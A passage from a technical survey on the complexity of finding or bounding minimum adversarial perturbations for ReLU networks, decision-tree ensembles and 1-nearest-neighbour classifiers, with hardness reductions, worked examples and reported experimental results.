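which is positive only when u exceeds 1 − 1/d. This is the faulty gadget of Katz and colleagues with one sign reversed, and here it works, because a half-selected set now contributes 0. Each element takes the largest value among its sets, and the output is the smallest value among the elements. A positive output requires a full cover in which every input exceeds 1 − 1/d. The minimum perturbation is thus 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover, and an approximation of one is an approximation of the other.

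The network has a unit for each set as well as each element, and it needs more ReLU units to compute the maxima and minima. If we count all these units, the argument supports only some constant multiple of ln n, rather than ln n itself.

General ReLU networks are much harder to approximate than the logarithmic factor suggests. Suppose we add one unit to the cut network, so that the label changes where φ(x) + ReLU(x₁ − R) reaches ½. If the graph has a positive cut, the minimum ℓ∞ perturbation from the origin is at most ¼, because the weights are whole numbers. If it has none, φ never helps the sum reach ½, so the label changes only once x₁ reaches R + ½. An algorithm that guarantees any approximation factor below 4R would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve an NP-hard problem. Since R = 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits to write down, even a factor exponential in the length of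 the network's description is NP-hard to achieve.

Finding the network's largest output instead of a distance meets the same obstacle. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating this maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. On the cube, the cut network's maximum is either 0 or at least 1, and any such approximation would distinguish the two cases. The paper also studies the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change. Dividing the lead by this constant would give a quick lower bound on the minimum perturbation, but computing the constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and approximating it is NP-hard with two. Under ℓ1, however, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks that are convex in their inputs.

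Good approximations are still possible on particular networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* gives a fast method for computing lower bounds alongside its theorem. On networks small enough for an exact solver, the bounds were within a factor of two to three of the true minimum, and the method ran more than 10,000 times faster than the solver.

### Noise on every weight

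All these networks have carefully chosen weights, and a small change to them might remove whatever makes the problem hard. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on some specially built problems. Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding random noise to the numbers in such problems makes the method's expected time polynomial. This approach, which averages over random noise added to a worst-case input, is called smoothed analysis.

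Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to exact verification of ReLU networks. An adversary chooses a network whose weights and constants lie between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, is then added to each of these numbers, and the result is rounded to a fine grid and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The inputs range over a cube of side 1, and no noise is added to the cube or the output threshold. He concludes that, even with one hidden layer, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve NP efficiently.

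The construction translates each three-literal clause into four ReLU units. Three of them compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each literal, where the literal's value ℓ is x or 1 − x, and enter the output with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the mean of the three literals, and enters with weight −1. At a corner of the cube, each true literal adds ⅓ and the fourth unit subtracts any excess over ⅓, so a clause with two true literals yields ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Every satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓, and every violated clause 0. When all inputs are ½, the literal units output 0 and the fourth unit subtracts 1/6, so each clause contributes −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum over the cube is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies.

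This would fail for plain 3-SAT because of the noise. With m clauses, a satisfiable formula reaches m/3 and an unsatisfiable one may reach (m − 1)/3, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of 1/6 on either side. The number of noisy coefficients grows with m. Soltanalian bounds how far each coefficient can move the output anywhere in the cube, and the bounds add up to an average shift of at most about 0.009m, which exceeds the margin when there are more than 18 clauses.

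A theorem by Håstad removes this obstacle. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment satisfies at most 9/10 of the clauses. (The fraction cannot be below 7/8, because a random assignment satisfies that many on average.) Satisfiable formulas now give a maximum of m/3, and the others give at most 3m/10. A threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, which grows as fast as the noise and stays larger than it. Because the noise is a sum of many independent terms, it rarely rises far above its average, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). With at least 64 clauses, which the construction ensures by copying the formula, that is below 0.04 per cent. If a fast exact verifier existed, a randomised algorithm could solve the distinguishing problem by adding the noise, running the verifier for up to a hundred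 times its expected running time and using its answer.

Soltanalian also ran numerical tests on networks built from up to 128 copies of an eight-clause block. When every block was unsatisfiable, so that the margin grew with the number of blocks, the noise level at which his guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011. When only one block was unsatisfiable, that level fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as blocks were added. The theorem's constant is also conservative. With noise of 0.042, about 86 times the theorem's level, the answer stayed correct in 69.5 per cent of cases for a single block and 99.1 per cent for 128. At 0.063, adding blocks no longer helped, because the noise systematically shifted the maximum to one side. The work is a technical report from July 2026, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language-model tools in exploring the proof and drafting the text, but the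 central identity is easy to check by hand and agreed with an independent solver on 18 random formulas.

Wurm considers whether an opponent, rather than random noise, can make a network violate its specification by choosing its weights from given small intervals. Even without ReLU units, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that most complexity theorists expect to lie outside NP. Unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other, so the linear programme that made affine networks easy is no longer linear.

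### Trained networks

These theorems don't show that the problem is hard for trained networks, which are neither worst-case networks nor worst-case networks with noise added. Noise of 0.0005 per weight produces only networks very close to one that encodes a formula, and there is no reason to think that training on images produces such a network. Soltanalian lists conditions under which polynomial algorithms remain possible: a monotone network, a fixed number of inputs, few undecided units, a special architecture, or margins that training produces.

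The number of undecided units is the easiest of these to relate to the constructions. In the cut network, every unit switches exactly at the starting point, so every unit is undecided in any ball around that point. This keeps the problem hard at any radius. An ordinary input to a trained network almost never lies on a switching point, and a small enough ball around it contains none. Noise would have a similar effect in a ball much narrower than the noise, because the random constants would move nearly all switching points outside the ball and most units would be decided. The cube in Soltanalian's theorem is much larger, about 2,000 times as wide as the noise.

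The difficulty of verifying a trained network therefore depends a lot on how many units are undecided in a ball of the radius to be verified. The theorems do not predict that number. Even a large number would not prove a network hard, since a solver may still be able to ignore most of those units, as Katz and colleagues' solver did on the collision-avoidance networks. A proof that trained networks are hard or easy to verify would have to start from a training procedure and a data distribution, but all the proofs above start from a formula, a graph or a collection of sets.

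## Tree ensembles: one tree is easy, many trees are hard

A ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces, and the constructions above encode a satisfying assignment among them. A decision tree has only as many pieces as leaves, and its output is constant on each piece, so an algorithm can check every piece and find the minimum adversarial perturbation in linear time. This stops working when a classifier adds the outputs of many trees, because each tree divides the input space differently and the sum depends on all the divisions at once.

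### The boxes of a single tree

Because each test involves only one feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf form an axis-aligned box, possibly unbounded. To move an input z into the box, each feature outside its permitted interval has to move to the nearer end of that interval, and the other features can stay the same. This change is the smallest possible under every norm. The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest such change over all the leaves with a different label from z.

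Take a tree that first tests whether x₁ > 10. If not, it gives the label B when x₂ > 8 and A otherwise. If so, it gives B when x₂ > 6 and A otherwise. The input (7, 4) has the label A. Reaching the first B box takes the change (0, 4), and reaching the other takes (3, 2). The box that needs (0, 4) is nearer under ℓ0 (1 against 2) and ℓ1 (4 against 5). The box that needs (3, 2) is nearer under ℓ2 (√13, about 3.61, against 4) and ℓ∞ (3 against 4). The norm decides which box wins, but the list of candidates is always the same. (Since the tests are strict, these distances are again limits.)

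*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this algorithm for ℓ∞, and *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to the other norms. Writing down a separate box for every leaf takes about n·d steps for a tree with n nodes and d features. The algorithm in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) takes only about n steps for all norms, because it keeps a single box in memory as it walks through the tree. Each test changes the box along only one feature, so the algorithm updates only one term of the distance.

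### One tree per clause

To prove hardness, Kantchelian and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m trees, one for each clause. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true when it exceeds 0.5. Each tree tests the three variables of its clause one after another. Only one combination of values makes the clause false, so exactly one path leads to a leaf that represents a false clause. That leaf has the value −m, and the other three have the value +1.

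For the clause ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c in the formula used earlier, the tree first tests a. If a is false, the clause is true and the tree outputs 1. If a is true, the tree tests b and outputs 1 if b is true. If b is false, it tests c and outputs 1 if c is false and −3 if c is true. The value is −3 because the formula has three clauses.

When all three clauses hold, the ensemble's sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. When one clause is false, the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. With m clauses, k of them false, the sum is m − k(m + 1), which is m for k = 0 and at most −1 for any larger k. The sum is therefore positive at some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is also in NP, since running the ensemble once checks a proposed input. That input can be written with few digits, because only each feature's position relative to the thresholds matters.

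Unlike the ReLU construction, this one needs no extra units to rule out fractional inputs, because the trees' tests convert every feature value to true or false. For example, a value of 0.5 counts as false and 0.51 counts as true.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues with proving hardness for trees of depth two, although the clause trees in that proof have depth three. Depth two is enough, but showing this takes a different reduction. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least k clauses of a formula with two literals per clause. Each clause becomes a tree with two tests that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Subtracting k − ½ from the total makes the sum positive exactly when at least k clauses are true.

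### No guaranteed approximation

Because a positive sum is hard to find at any distance, the proof also rules out approximation guarantees, although Kantchelian and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

Any assignment can serve as the starting input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the sum there is positive, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the label is negative, and an adversarial perturbation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If a polynomial-time attack always found a label-changing perturbation when one existed, even one a million times larger than necessary, we could decide 3-SAT in polynomial time by running the attack and checking its output. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee a perturbation within any finite factor of the minimum size on all ensembles.

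This argument relies on ensembles that give every input the same label, for which no minimum exists. Adding one tree fixes this for most norms. Let the new tree test an extra feature x₀, which starts at 0, and output m² + 1 if x₀ > R and 0 otherwise. The clause trees never add up to less than −m², so raising x₀ past R always changes the label. If the formula is satisfiable, moving variables across their thresholds, by at most ½ each, also changes the label, so the minimum for n variables is at most n/2 under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If it is unsatisfiable, the minimum is R. An algorithm that estimated the minimum within any factor below 2R/n could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. With R = 2ⁿ, even an exponentially large approximation factor is hard to achieve, as it was for ReLU networks. Under ℓ0, changing x₀ counts as only 1 however large R is, so this construction fails and only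 the argument about attacks applies.

The problem also remains hard when perturbations are small. If the variables start at 0.499 or 0.501 instead of 0 or 1, every assignment lies within an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.001, and starting values closer to 0.5 make this distance as small as one likes.

### Overlapping boxes as a clique problem

Chen and colleagues show more precisely where the difficulty lies by turning verification into a graph problem. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so the ensemble's sum depends only on this combination of leaves. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are 16¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 121 digits. Most of them are impossible because no input lies in the boxes of all their leaves at once.

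The graph for a given radius has one vertex for every leaf whose box some permitted perturbation can reach. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so with K trees a clique has at most K vertices. Chen and colleagues prove that under ℓ∞ the cliques with K vertices are exactly the combinations of leaves that some permitted input reaches. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls these combinations the ensemble's output configurations. Verification then means checking whether the leaf values of any such clique add up to a number of the opposite sign.

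In the ensemble built from clauses, each leaf with the value +1 stands for one way of making its clause true. The tree for a ∨ b ∨ c has one such leaf for "a true" and another for "a false, b true". The tree for ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c has one for "a false". No edge joins "a true" to "a false". Edges do join "a false, b true", "a false" and the third tree's leaf "b true, c true" to one another, so these three leaves form a clique with the sum 3, which corresponds to a satisfying assignment.

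Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common region. Along any one feature, each box covers an interval. The interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so the last start comes before the first end, and every interval covers the stretch between them. The boxes therefore share a range of values along every feature, and these ranges together form a smaller box that lies inside all of them. This isn't true of all shapes, since the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no point in common.

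Under ℓ∞ the set of permitted perturbations is also a box, so the same argument applies. Under other norms it isn't, and checking pairs is not enough. Suppose the input is (0, 0), the ℓ1 radius is 1, one leaf requires x₁ ≥ 0.6 and another requires x₂ ≥ 0.6. A permitted perturbation can reach either leaf and the two boxes overlap, but reaching both takes an ℓ1 change of at least 1.2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a step that computes the intersection of the boxes in a clique and its distance from the input.

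Finding the best clique is NP-hard for graphs in general, but verification is easy in two cases. The first is a fixed number of trees. K trees with at most n leaves each have at most n^K combinations of leaves, which is polynomial in n when K is fixed. Three trees with 16 leaves each have only 4,096 combinations. The second is a small number of features, because a graph of m overlapping boxes in d dimensions has only on the order of (2m)^d maximal cliques. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each and two features, this is about 10 million. With hundreds of features, the bound is too large to be useful.

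Restricting the perturbation to one feature also makes the problem easy, however many features the model has. Kantchelian and colleagues find the best single-feature change by searching every tree and abandoning a branch as soon as it would require changing a second feature. This takes little more than linear time. They repeat the search, applying the best change each time, until the label flips, which gives a fast attack under ℓ0. The attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because the best first change may not belong to the smallest set of changes that flips the label.

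For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute lower bounds on the minimum perturbation. The simplest method ignores the edges and adds up the value of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. If this sum leaves the label unchanged, no permitted perturbation can change it. On the clause ensemble, with a radius large enough to reach every assignment, this method cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, because each clause can be made true on its own and the sum is therefore always m.

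To tighten the bound, they put the trees into small groups and list all the cliques within each group. The leaves in a clique share a box, so each clique can become a leaf of a new, larger tree, and they can repeat the procedure with fewer trees. On the clause ensemble, merging a group amounts to checking whether all its clauses can be true together. Merging everything gives the exact answer but may take exponential time, so they stop early. On each of nine standard ensembles of boosted trees, where each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, their average lower bound was between 66 and 100 per cent of the exact minimum, which a much slower mixed-integer solver computed. The theorems rule out guaranteeing such bounds for all ensembles, but they are evidently achievable on ensembles trained on ordinary data.

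### Trees with a single test

Hardness for all norms sets in at depth two. A tree of depth one, called a decision stump, makes a single test and has two leaves. An ensemble of stumps has no conflicts between trees that use different features. As *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) exploits, one can group the stumps by the feature they test and write the ensemble's sum as

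F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where each gⱼ is a step function of one feature. To find out whether any input has a negative sum, it is enough to minimise each gⱼ separately. Existence is therefore easy for stumps, and any remaining hardness has to come from the limit on the size of the perturbation.

Suppose the sum is 10.5 at the input and three features can lower it. Changing the first by 2 lowers the sum by 3, changing the second by 4 lowers it by 5, and changing the third by 5 lowers it by 6. The label flips when the total reduction exceeds 10.5.

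Under ℓ∞, each feature can change by the full radius r regardless of changes to the others, so an algorithm can add up the lowest value of each gⱼ within r of the input. A radius of 4 allows only the reductions 3 and 5, which are not enough. A radius of 5 allows all three, so the minimum radius is 5.

The ℓ0 norm counts only how many features change. The algorithm computes the largest reduction each feature can achieve, sorts these reductions and takes the largest first. Here the two largest add up to 6 + 5 = 11, which is enough, so the minimum is 2 features.

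Under ℓ1 the distance is the sum of the changes to the features, so both the size of each change and its effect matter. The first feature offers the largest reduction per unit of change, 1.5, against 1.25 for the second and 1.2 for the third. A greedy algorithm that takes the highest ratio first would change all three features, for a total distance of 11. The best solution changes only the second and third, which gives a reduction of 11 at a distance of 4 + 5 = 9. The same two features are best under ℓ2, at a distance of √41, about 6.4.

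This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. It asks for a choice of items with a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. Wang, Zhang and colleagues translate it into stumps by giving each item one stump and its own feature, which starts at 0. Changing the feature by the item's weight crosses the stump's threshold and lowers the sum by the item's value. If the sum starts at D − ½ and all the values are whole numbers, an ℓ1 perturbation of size C can make the sum negative exactly when a suitable choice of items exists. The published proof starts the sum at D instead, so a choice worth exactly D brings it to 0 but not below. Subtracting ½ fixes this. For ℓ2, the threshold is the square root of the weight, rounded to enough digits, because ℓ2 limits the sum of the squared changes. The same idea works for every p between 0 and infinity.

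Knapsack is one of the milder NP-hard problems because it is hard only when its numbers have many digits. If the budget is a small whole number, one can solve it by filling in a table of the largest reduction that the features considered so far can achieve with each whole amount up to the budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and round in the direction that keeps the answer a valid lower bound. They compared this method with an exact solver under ℓ1, using ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets. The share of test inputs that were misclassified or not proved robust differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

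A standard knapsack technique guarantees an approximation of the minimum ℓ1 perturbation of a stump ensemble to within 1 per cent, or any other fixed percentage, in polynomial time. It tries each possible size for the largest single change in the best solution, and there are no more candidates than thresholds. For each candidate, it discards all larger changes and rounds the size of every remaining change up to a multiple of η/d times the candidate. With the correct candidate, rounding adds at most a fraction η to the total, and the table has only about d²/η columns. For trees of depth two, no finite approximation ratio can be guaranteed in polynomial time, since it is hard even to decide whether any input gets a different label.

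### Ensembles built to be verified

Stumps are easy to verify under ℓ∞, but a model that cannot combine features within a tree may be too weak for the task. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues keep deeper trees and restrict their thresholds instead. They fix a radius k before training and require what they call a large-spread ensemble, in which any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart.

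The restriction prevents attacks on different trees from interfering. Suppose one tree has a threshold of 10 for a feature, another has a threshold of 12 for the same feature, the feature's value is 11, and k is 2. An attacker may be able to fool one tree by lowering the value and the other by raising it, but cannot do both. If the thresholds are instead 12 and 17, no value lies within 2 of both, so a permitted change to this feature can affect at most one tree. In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and an attacker can add them together.

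Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues consider ensembles that classify by majority vote. With 101 trees, an attacker has to make 51 of them vote wrongly. The verifier runs the single-tree algorithm on each tree, sorts the trees by the size of the change they require, and combines the 51 smallest sizes. Under ℓ1 it adds them, under ℓ2 it adds their squares and takes the root, and under ℓ∞ it takes the largest. For N nodes and m trees, this takes on the order of N + m log m steps under any norm. If the minimum perturbation is at most k, the verifier finds it exactly. Otherwise it shows only that the minimum is larger than k, because attacks on different trees may interfere again beyond that radius.

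Part of the difficulty moves from verification to training. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a trained ensemble is NP-hard. In experiments with ordinary random forests, which are ensembles of separately trained trees, every pair of trees violated the large-spread condition, so choosing a subset could not work on its own. The training method therefore picks trees with few conflicts and moves the thresholds that still conflict apart by random amounts. For larger ensembles, it also divides the features among groups of trees, so that trees in different groups cannot conflict.

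The drop in accuracy depends on the data and on k. The following results are for 101 trees of depth at most six, at the largest ℓ∞ radius tested on each dataset. "Robust" means the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius.

| Dataset | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
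| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of clothing | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA, malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam, spam pages | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The results for ordinary forests are given as ranges because the verifier for general ensembles did not decide every input within its one-second limit. On the MNIST forest, it left 166 test digits undecided even after ten minutes each, whereas the large-spread verifier needed less than a second for every digit. Large-spread forests are much less accurate than ordinary ones on the two security datasets. On malware, the error rate rises from 2 per cent to 12 per cent, and an ordinary forest of only 25 trees of depth four achieves the same accuracy of 0.88.

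Most boosted ensembles add real-valued scores instead of counting votes, so the attacker again faces a knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) studies large-spread ensembles of this kind. In these ensembles, the attacker can no longer just change the trees that need the smallest perturbations, because a small perturbation may hardly move the sum while a larger one moves it a lot. This trade-off disappears under ℓ∞, because attacks on different trees use different features and the norm limits each feature separately. The verifier can therefore pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree and add up the values, in linear time. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' lower bounds does the same calculation, and is exact on large-spread ensembles.

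Verification remains NP-hard under ℓ1. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. The earlier theorem about stumps also implies hardness under both ℓ1 and ℓ2, because each stump in its construction uses a different feature, which makes the ensemble large-spread for every k.

They also claim hardness under ℓ0, but this part of their theorem appears to be mistaken. The reduction does not run in polynomial time, because it creates s features for a number s, and a number with 30 binary digits can therefore require a billion features. Their own algorithm for this case fills in a table with one row per tree and one column for each possible number of changed features. That number never exceeds d, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. However, the condition is very restrictive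 under ℓ0. A changed feature may take any value and cross all its thresholds, so attacks on different trees stay separate only if no two trees use the same feature.

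## 1-nearest-neighbour with Euclidean distance: a polynomial-time algorithm

Any stored example with a different label is itself an adversarial input for 1-NN, so the only difficulty is finding the nearest adversarial input. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues finds it in polynomial time by solving one convex quadratic programme for each stored example with a different label.

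### From distances to linear inequalities

Let z be the input, and choose a stored example x_j with a different label. The perturbed input z + δ is at least as near to x_j as to some example x_i with z's own label when

‖z + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − x_i‖².

If we multiply out both sides, each contains the term ‖δ‖². These terms cancel, which leaves

δ · (x_j − x_i) ≥ ½ (‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²).

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the condition is linear in δ. Its boundary is the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between x_i and x_j. Each stored example with z's label gives one such inequality, and the perturbations that satisfy all of them form a convex polyhedron. Minimising ‖δ‖² over this polyhedron gives the shortest perturbation that brings the input at least as near to x_j as to any example with z's label. The algorithm repeats this for every x_j with a different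 label and keeps the shortest result.

The inequalities don't compare x_j with other examples whose labels differ from z's. If one of those examples is nearer to z + δ than x_j is, the predicted label still differs from z's. The method therefore works for any number of labels.

Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that convex quadratic programmes are solvable in polynomial time. With n stored examples and d features, the algorithm solves fewer than n programmes, each with d variables and fewer than n inequalities, so the total time is polynomial in n and d. Constructing the Voronoi cells, by contrast, takes time exponential in d.

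Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues published the same method at about the same time in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019). They credit *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) with it as well.

### Why the shortest way is not straight towards an example

Take z = (0, 0), one stored example with the same label at (0, 1), and one with a different label at (3, 0). The only inequality is

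3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ ½ (9 − 1) = 4.

The shortest δ that satisfies it is (1.2, −0.4), which is perpendicular to the bisector and has length 4/√10, about 1.265. The perturbed input is then √3.4 from both examples. Moving straight towards (3, 0) reaches the bisector at (4/3, 0), a distance of about 1.333. The shorter perturbation also moves away from (0, 1), which helps because the classification depends only on which example is closer.

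According to Wang and colleagues, Sitawarin and Wagner claimed in 2019 that the minimum perturbation always lies on a straight line from z to an example with a different label. That would have given a linear-time algorithm, but the example refutes the claim. The error can be arbitrarily large. If the example with z's label is at (9.9, 1) and the other at (10, 0), the smallest perturbation along the straight line is 4.95, while the overall minimum is 0.49.

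The difference is also considerable on real data. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that the average perturbation was 1.851 when moving straight towards a nearby example and 1.755 for the best of ten such attempts, compared with a true minimum of 1.491. Yang and colleagues found that a similar attack under ℓ∞ needed between 1.2 and 2.9 times the minimum on nine datasets. Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) that their gradient-based attack also needs larger perturbations than the exact method.

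A third example at (0, −1), with the same label as z, adds the inequality 3δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 4. The point (1.2, −0.4) violates it, because 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. The new example is the nearest stored example to that point, so the label does not change there. The minimum is now (4/3, 0), where the two bisectors meet. The straight line happens to give this minimum, but finding the distance to each bisector separately no longer does.

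### Reaching a corner without listing the corners

A polyhedron described by few inequalities can have a huge number of corners. Suppose the only example with a different label is at the origin, and 2d examples with z's label lie at distance 2 from it, one in each direction along each axis. The points at least as close to the origin as to any other example form a cube that reaches from −1 to 1 in every coordinate. With 784 features, 1,569 stored examples produce a cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Yet the point of the cube nearest to z = (3, …, 3) is easy to find, because lowering every coordinate to 1 gives it directly.

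Other polyhedra are also convex, although they have no such simple rule. If a permitted perturbation is not the shortest, moving it slightly towards the shortest makes it shorter and keeps it inside the polyhedron. The search therefore has no local minima like those where attacks on neural networks get stuck, and an algorithm can keep improving a single point instead of comparing corners.

A permitted δ is the shortest if and only if it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors x_j − x_i whose bisectors contain z + δ. A solver can use this condition to check whether it has reached the minimum. In the example with three stored points, (4/3, 0) is 2/9 of (3, −1) plus 2/9 of (3, 1). In 100 programmes for MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that an average of about 50 multiples were non-zero, out of several thousand. A solver that adds one bisector at a time and adjusts its multiple can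 find the right set quickly, whereas trying every set of 50 would be infeasible.

### Lower bounds

These multiples also prove lower bounds. For a fixed x_j, write aᵢ for x_j − xᵢ and cᵢ for the right-hand side of the corresponding inequality, so that every permitted δ satisfies aᵢ · δ ≥ cᵢ. Choose any non-negative weights λᵢ, multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. With v = Σ λᵢaᵢ this gives v · δ ≥ Σ λᵢcᵢ. Since ‖δ − v‖² cannot be negative, ½‖δ‖² is at least v · δ − ½‖v‖², and therefore

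½‖δ‖² ≥ Σ λᵢcᵢ − ½‖Σ λᵢaᵢ‖².

The dual problem is to choose the weights that maximise the right-hand side. If no example with z's label coincides with x_j, the two sides are equal at the maximum and the shortest δ is v. With three stored points, the weights 2/9 and 2/9 make the right-hand side 16/9 − 8/9 = 8/9, which is half of (4/3)².

An attacker needs to solve only one programme, or even just find one permitted δ for one x_j, to have an upper bound on the minimum. A verifier needs weights for every x_j with a different label, because any of them might be the easiest to reach. But the weights need not be optimal. If only one weight is non-zero, its best value is easy to calculate, and the resulting bound on ‖δ‖ is the distance from z to a single bisector. To reach x_j the input has to cross every bisector that separates them, so we may take the farthest one. Taking the least favourable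 x_j then gives

ε* ≥ min over j of max over i of max(0, ‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖).

This is the fast verification method that gave a bound of 1.370 on MNIST, about 8 per cent below the true minimum. With three stored points the bound is 1.265 and the minimum is 1.333, because both bisectors are 1.265 away but their intersection is farther. The gap can be much larger, as in the cube example, where every relevant bisector is at distance 2 from z but the corner is at distance 2√d, or 56 for 784 features.

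Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, compare this bound with an older one by Saralajew and colleagues. The older bound is half the difference between the distance to the nearest example with a different label and the distance to the nearest one with z's label. It follows from the triangle inequality alone, since a perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, and so it holds for any distance. In the example it is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The bisector bound for a pair of examples equals half the difference of the distances multiplied by

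(‖z − x_j‖ + ‖z − x_i‖) / ‖x_j − x_i‖,

and by the triangle inequality this factor is never below 1. It is large when the two examples are close together and z is far from both.

Voráček and Hein study classifiers that learn a limited number of prototypes and compare inputs with these instead of the training examples. The mathematics is the same as for 1-NN. For a model with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, the older bound averaged 0.39 and the bisector bound 1.86. Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 raised the bisector bound to 1.96, and the exact minimum under the same restriction was 1.99.

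They also give a test of whether the bound is exact. It takes the pair of examples that determines the bound, finds the closest point on their bisector, and checks whether this point satisfies all the other inequalities for the same x_j. If it does, the bound equals the minimum and no quadratic programme is needed. Under ℓ2, the point passed this test for 33 per cent of the correctly classified MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it passed for 73 per cent with a model of 1,280 prototypes.

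When the test fails, the bounds still reduce the number of programmes to solve. Once a solver has found a perturbation of length 1.5, it can skip every x_j with a separating bisector more than 1.5 away from z. Wang and colleagues start with the nearest examples, whose programmes tend to give short perturbations, and then skip as many of the others as they can. An MNIST digit has about 54,000 programmes, and they had to solve fewer than three on average.

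### Ties and strict inequalities

An input on a bisector is equally near to two examples with different labels, so the classifier needs a rule for ties. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) considers two labels, positive and negative, and counts ties as positive. The paper studies how to find the closest "counterfactual explanation" of a label, which is the same as a minimum adversarial perturbation.

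If z is negative, points on the boundary of the positive region are positive, so the inequalities are non-strict, as above. A perturbation of size at most r then exists exactly when the minimum of ‖δ‖² is at most r². Comparing squares avoids irrational numbers such as 4/√10.

If z is positive, the perturbed input must be strictly nearer to a negative example than to every positive one. There is then no shortest perturbation, because the lengths can approach their lower limit but never reach it. Barceló and colleagues first check that some point satisfies all the strict inequalities, then replace them with non-strict ones and minimise as before. The answer is yes exactly when the minimum is strictly less than r². With three stored points and r = 4/3, the answer to the decision version is therefore yes if z is negative and no if z is positive. For any larger r, it is yes in both cases.

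The preliminary check matters when the same point is stored once as positive and once as negative. Ties count as positive, and no input is strictly nearer to the negative copy than to the positive one. The strict inequality for this pair is 0 > 0, which is false, but the non-strict version is 0 ≥ 0, which excludes nothing. For 1-NN, it is enough to check for such duplicates, because any other negative example x_j satisfies its own strict inequalities. For the same reason, if the minimum lies on the boundary, even a tiny step from there towards x_j makes all the inequalities strict.

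The theorem of Barceló and colleagues covers any fixed odd number of neighbours. They rely on the result of Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan and mention a very similar 2025 algorithm by Magagnini and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had already settled the single-neighbour case in 2019, apart from the careful treatment of ties, but Barceló and colleagues do not cite them and describe the complexity of such problems for nearest-neighbour classifiers as unexplored.

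### Other perturbation norms

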